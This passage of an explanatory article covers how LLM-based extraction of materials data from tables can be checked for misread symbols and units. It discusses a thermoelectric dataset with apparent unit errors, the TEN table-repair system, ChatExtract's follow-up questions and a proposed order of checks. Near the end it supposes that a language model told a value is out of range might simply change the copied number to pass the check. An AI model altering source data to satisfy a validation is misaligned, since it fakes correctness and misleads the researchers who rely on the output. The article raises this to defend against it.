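The fourth row shows a misread symbol in the narrow sense. Thermoelectric papers often list the heat carried by crystal vibrations separately, under a symbol such as a subscripted κ, and a parser could mistake it for the total. The error in the last row goes undetected because the formula squares S, which removes the sign. The sign matters to researchers because it shows whether positive or negative charges carry the current.

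The program needs some tolerance for rounding. If S is really 205 μV/K and the table rounds it to 200, the calculated ZT is about 5% too low. Unit errors usually change the result by a factor of ten or more, so a tolerance of 20% would still catch them. But a mismatch doesn't show which column is wrong, and it may arise because an author printed the best ZT next to values measured at another temperature.

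### A real dataset that fails

A published dataset shows why this check is worth running. In *Automated Extraction of Material Properties Using LLM-Based AI Agents*, Ghosh and Tewari (2025) used GPT-4.1 Mini to extract thermoelectric data from about 10,000 papers. The dataset has 27,822 records and cost $112 in model fees, about one cent per paper. Their software compared table values with values in the text and converted everything to standard units.

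Their dataset includes the power factor, which is S²σ. These are the medians that they report:

| Quantity | Median |
|---|---|
| Seebeck coefficient | 90 μV/K |
| Electrical conductivity | 370 S/m |
| Power factor | 2.0 W/(m·K²) |
| Thermal conductivity | 1.07 W/(m·K) |
| ZT | 0.75 |

From the first two rows, S²σ comes to about 0.000003 W/(m·K²). The reported power factor is nearly 700,000 times larger.

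Even with a Seebeck coefficient of 200 μV/K, the gap is a factor of about 135,000. The medians don't have to fit the formula exactly, because they come from different sets of records, and negative coefficients pull the Seebeck median down, but neither effect explains a gap this large.

Wrong unit labels would explain most of the discrepancy. ZT is the power factor times T divided by κ, so a power factor of 2.0 W/(m·K²) would give a ZT of about 560 at 300 K. If the 2.0 is really in milliwatts, ZT is 0.56, close to the reported median. A power factor of 2.0 mW/(m·K²) and a Seebeck coefficient of 200 μV/K also require a conductivity of 500 S/cm, so many of the conductivities may really be in S/cm too. Only the individual records could confirm this.

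Ghosh and Tewari tested their system on 50 papers and reported an F1 of 0.889 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The test covered ZT, the Seebeck coefficient and thermal conductivity, but not electrical conductivity or the power factor, the two quantities that look wrong here.

### Columns without a partner

A relation check needs enough columns to complete a formula. The cable table has only k and tan δ, which can vary independently. If it also had a column for the loss part of the permittivity, ε″, the program could test whether k × tan δ equals the printed value. A match in all six rows would be strong evidence that k is relative permittivity.

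A column on its own can't be checked against other columns. If it also contains pure numbers, a dimension check can't help either, so the only checks left are the symbol's definition and the expected range of its values. Relative permittivity often appears in tables like this, so it is one of the harder quantities to check automatically.

Sometimes the values needed for a check are elsewhere in the document. Lackovic's formula for the capacitance of a cable uses k, so k could be calculated from a measured capacitance and the cable's dimensions. A program would have to find those values and be sure that they belong to the same cable.

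### Rules for the shape of a table

Some systems combine a model with fixed rules but test something other than whether symbols are read correctly. *TEN* (Mehrotra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that rebuilds tables from text that has lost its rows and columns, for example after being copied from a PDF.

A language model first drafts a table. A program then checks it for signs of damage, such as words in a column of numbers, two values in one cell, unmatched brackets, empty rows, or a number like 12,345 split into 12 and 345. The program also measures how much of the original text is in the table and how much of the table is not in the original. A second model reads the program's warnings, dismisses false alarms and writes instructions for another attempt. Most tables need two or three rounds.

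To see which part helped, the researchers removed the program, the second model or both. These are the percentages of tables that came out exactly right, with about 1,000 tables from each source:

| Feedback | Wikipedia | Damaged data files | Scientific articles | Company reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 60.3% | 17.2% | 12.9% |
| Program only | 20.4% | 68.9% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Second model only | 27.9% | 72.5% | 22.8% | 18.7% |
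| Both | 36.8% | 81.6% | 61.6% | 21.7% |

The combination was best everywhere, but the gain ranged from about 9 percentage points on company reports to 44 on scientific articles. Company reports often have several levels of headings, which are hard to recover from plain text. In a user study, 21 spreadsheet users rated TEN's tables as more accurate than a weaker version's, but checking and correcting them didn't take significantly less effort.

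TEN takes 5 to 15 seconds and costs $0.08 to $0.15 per table, nearly all of it for the language models. The program itself runs in less than 0.05 seconds.

None of the program's rules would catch the error in the cable table, because every column has the right kind of content. The program might even flag the wrong column, since "8.0 × 10⁻³" contains two numbers and could look like two merged cells. Mehrotra and colleagues say that adapting the rules to a new field takes only modest additions, such as the format of medical codes. Checking the meaning of k would take larger additions, because the program would need information about plastics.

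### Asking the model whether it is sure

*Extracting Accurate Materials Data from Research Papers with Conversational Language Models* (Polak and Morgan, 2023) describes ChatExtract, an older method that questions the model about its own answer. Polak and Morgan designed it for sentences. The user names a property, and the model first decides whether a sentence gives a value for it. The software then adds the preceding sentence and the title of the paper the sentence came from, since one of them usually names the material.

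If the sentence has only one value, the model gives the material, number and unit, and is allowed to answer that any of them is missing. If it has several, the model puts them in a small table. The software then prompts the model to check each entry with a yes-or-no question that suggests the entry may be wrong. It repeats the passage with every question and discards the data after a "no".

The main test used bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists being squeezed from all sides. Polak and Morgan chose it because papers often report other kinds of stiffness next to it, with similar names, similar values and the same unit. The test had 100 sentences with bulk moduli and 1,912 with numbers but no bulk moduli.

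GPT-4 reached a precision of 90.8% and a recall of 87.7%. Without the follow-up questions, its precision fell to 42.7%. For the older GPT-3.5, precision fell from 70.1% to 26.5%. The questions also worked better within one conversation. When the researchers started a new conversation for each question, GPT-3.5 rejected too many correct answers.

The large gain came almost entirely from sentences with no bulk modulus, where the model had reported one anyway. In sentences that contained one, removing the questions lowered precision only slightly. Some of the false reports may have been other quantities in gigapascals, so the result is still relevant to misread symbols. But the user had already named the property in words, so the model didn't have to work out what a letter meant.

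For the cable table, the wording of the question would matter. Asking "Is 5.8 the thermal conductivity of PVC?" may lead the model to assume the same meaning of k again. If asked "Does the text say what k stands for?", the model could correctly answer no even without the title.

### Which checks would have caught k?

Nobody has published a test of these checks on the cable table, but we can work out most of the results from the table and the manual:

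| Check | Would it expose the error? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Include the title | probably, but the model could ignore it | a few more words in the prompt |
| Require a quotation with the symbol and its name | yes | a text search and a list of synonyms |
| Allow "undefined" | yes, if the model used it | an extra line in the prompt, and someone to look up the symbol |
| Link the name to a vocabulary | no | a vocabulary and a search |
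| Compare the unit | it would raise a question | the printed unit and a list of expected ones |
| Range for all materials | no | one range per quantity |
| Range for polymers | yes, in all six rows | a range for each quantity and type of material |
| Formula connecting the columns | no, because a column is missing | a formula and enough columns |
| TEN's rules | no | $0.08 to $0.15 per table for the whole system |
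| ChatExtract's questions | uncertain | several more questions for the model |

Checking the quoted definition is the most useful for the effort it takes, because it needs no knowledge of cables and the same program works for every field. It fails when the definition is missing or wrong. The strongest check is then to compare the value with the range for polymers, but someone has to compile the ranges first. That is reasonable for a project about one family of materials and much harder for a parser that accepts any manual.

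### An order of use

The most efficient order of checks starts with the document. The parser collects the text around the table, and the model either quotes a definition for each symbol or marks it "undefined". A program confirms that the quotations appear in the text. The parser then links each name to a vocabulary so the program can look up the expected units, ranges and formulas.

The physical checks should also cover defined symbols, since authors sometimes mislabel a column. For an undefined symbol, the program can test every meaning on a list. If k were undefined in the cable table, the program would rule out the Boltzmann constant because it doesn't vary between materials, thermal conductivity because the values are too high, and wavenumber because it would need a unit. That would leave relative permittivity, which the parser should record as "inferred" because the right meaning might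 not have been on the list.

When a record fails a check, the software should lock the copied numbers and printed units before asking the model to fix it, so that the model can change only the interpretation. Otherwise, if the check reports that the thermal conductivity of PVC must be between 0.1 and 0.3, the model could satisfy it by changing 5.8 to 0.18.

Specialists then see the symbols that are still unresolved. Here is an invented example with 1,000 tables and three symbols in each:

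| Result | Symbols | For a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Defined, and passes the physical checks | 2,350 | 0 |
| Defined, but fails one | 50 | 50 |
| Undefined, with one possible meaning left | 400 | 0 |
| Undefined, with several or none left | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 3,000 | 250 |

At two minutes per symbol, the specialists would need a little over eight hours, compared with 100 hours for checking everything. The time saved depends mostly on how many papers define their symbols near the table, which varies between fields.

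The specialist should see the original page, the meanings not yet ruled out, and the check that failed. A single answer then settles how to read every value in the column. The software shouldn't apply that answer to the whole document, because k may mean something else on a later page.
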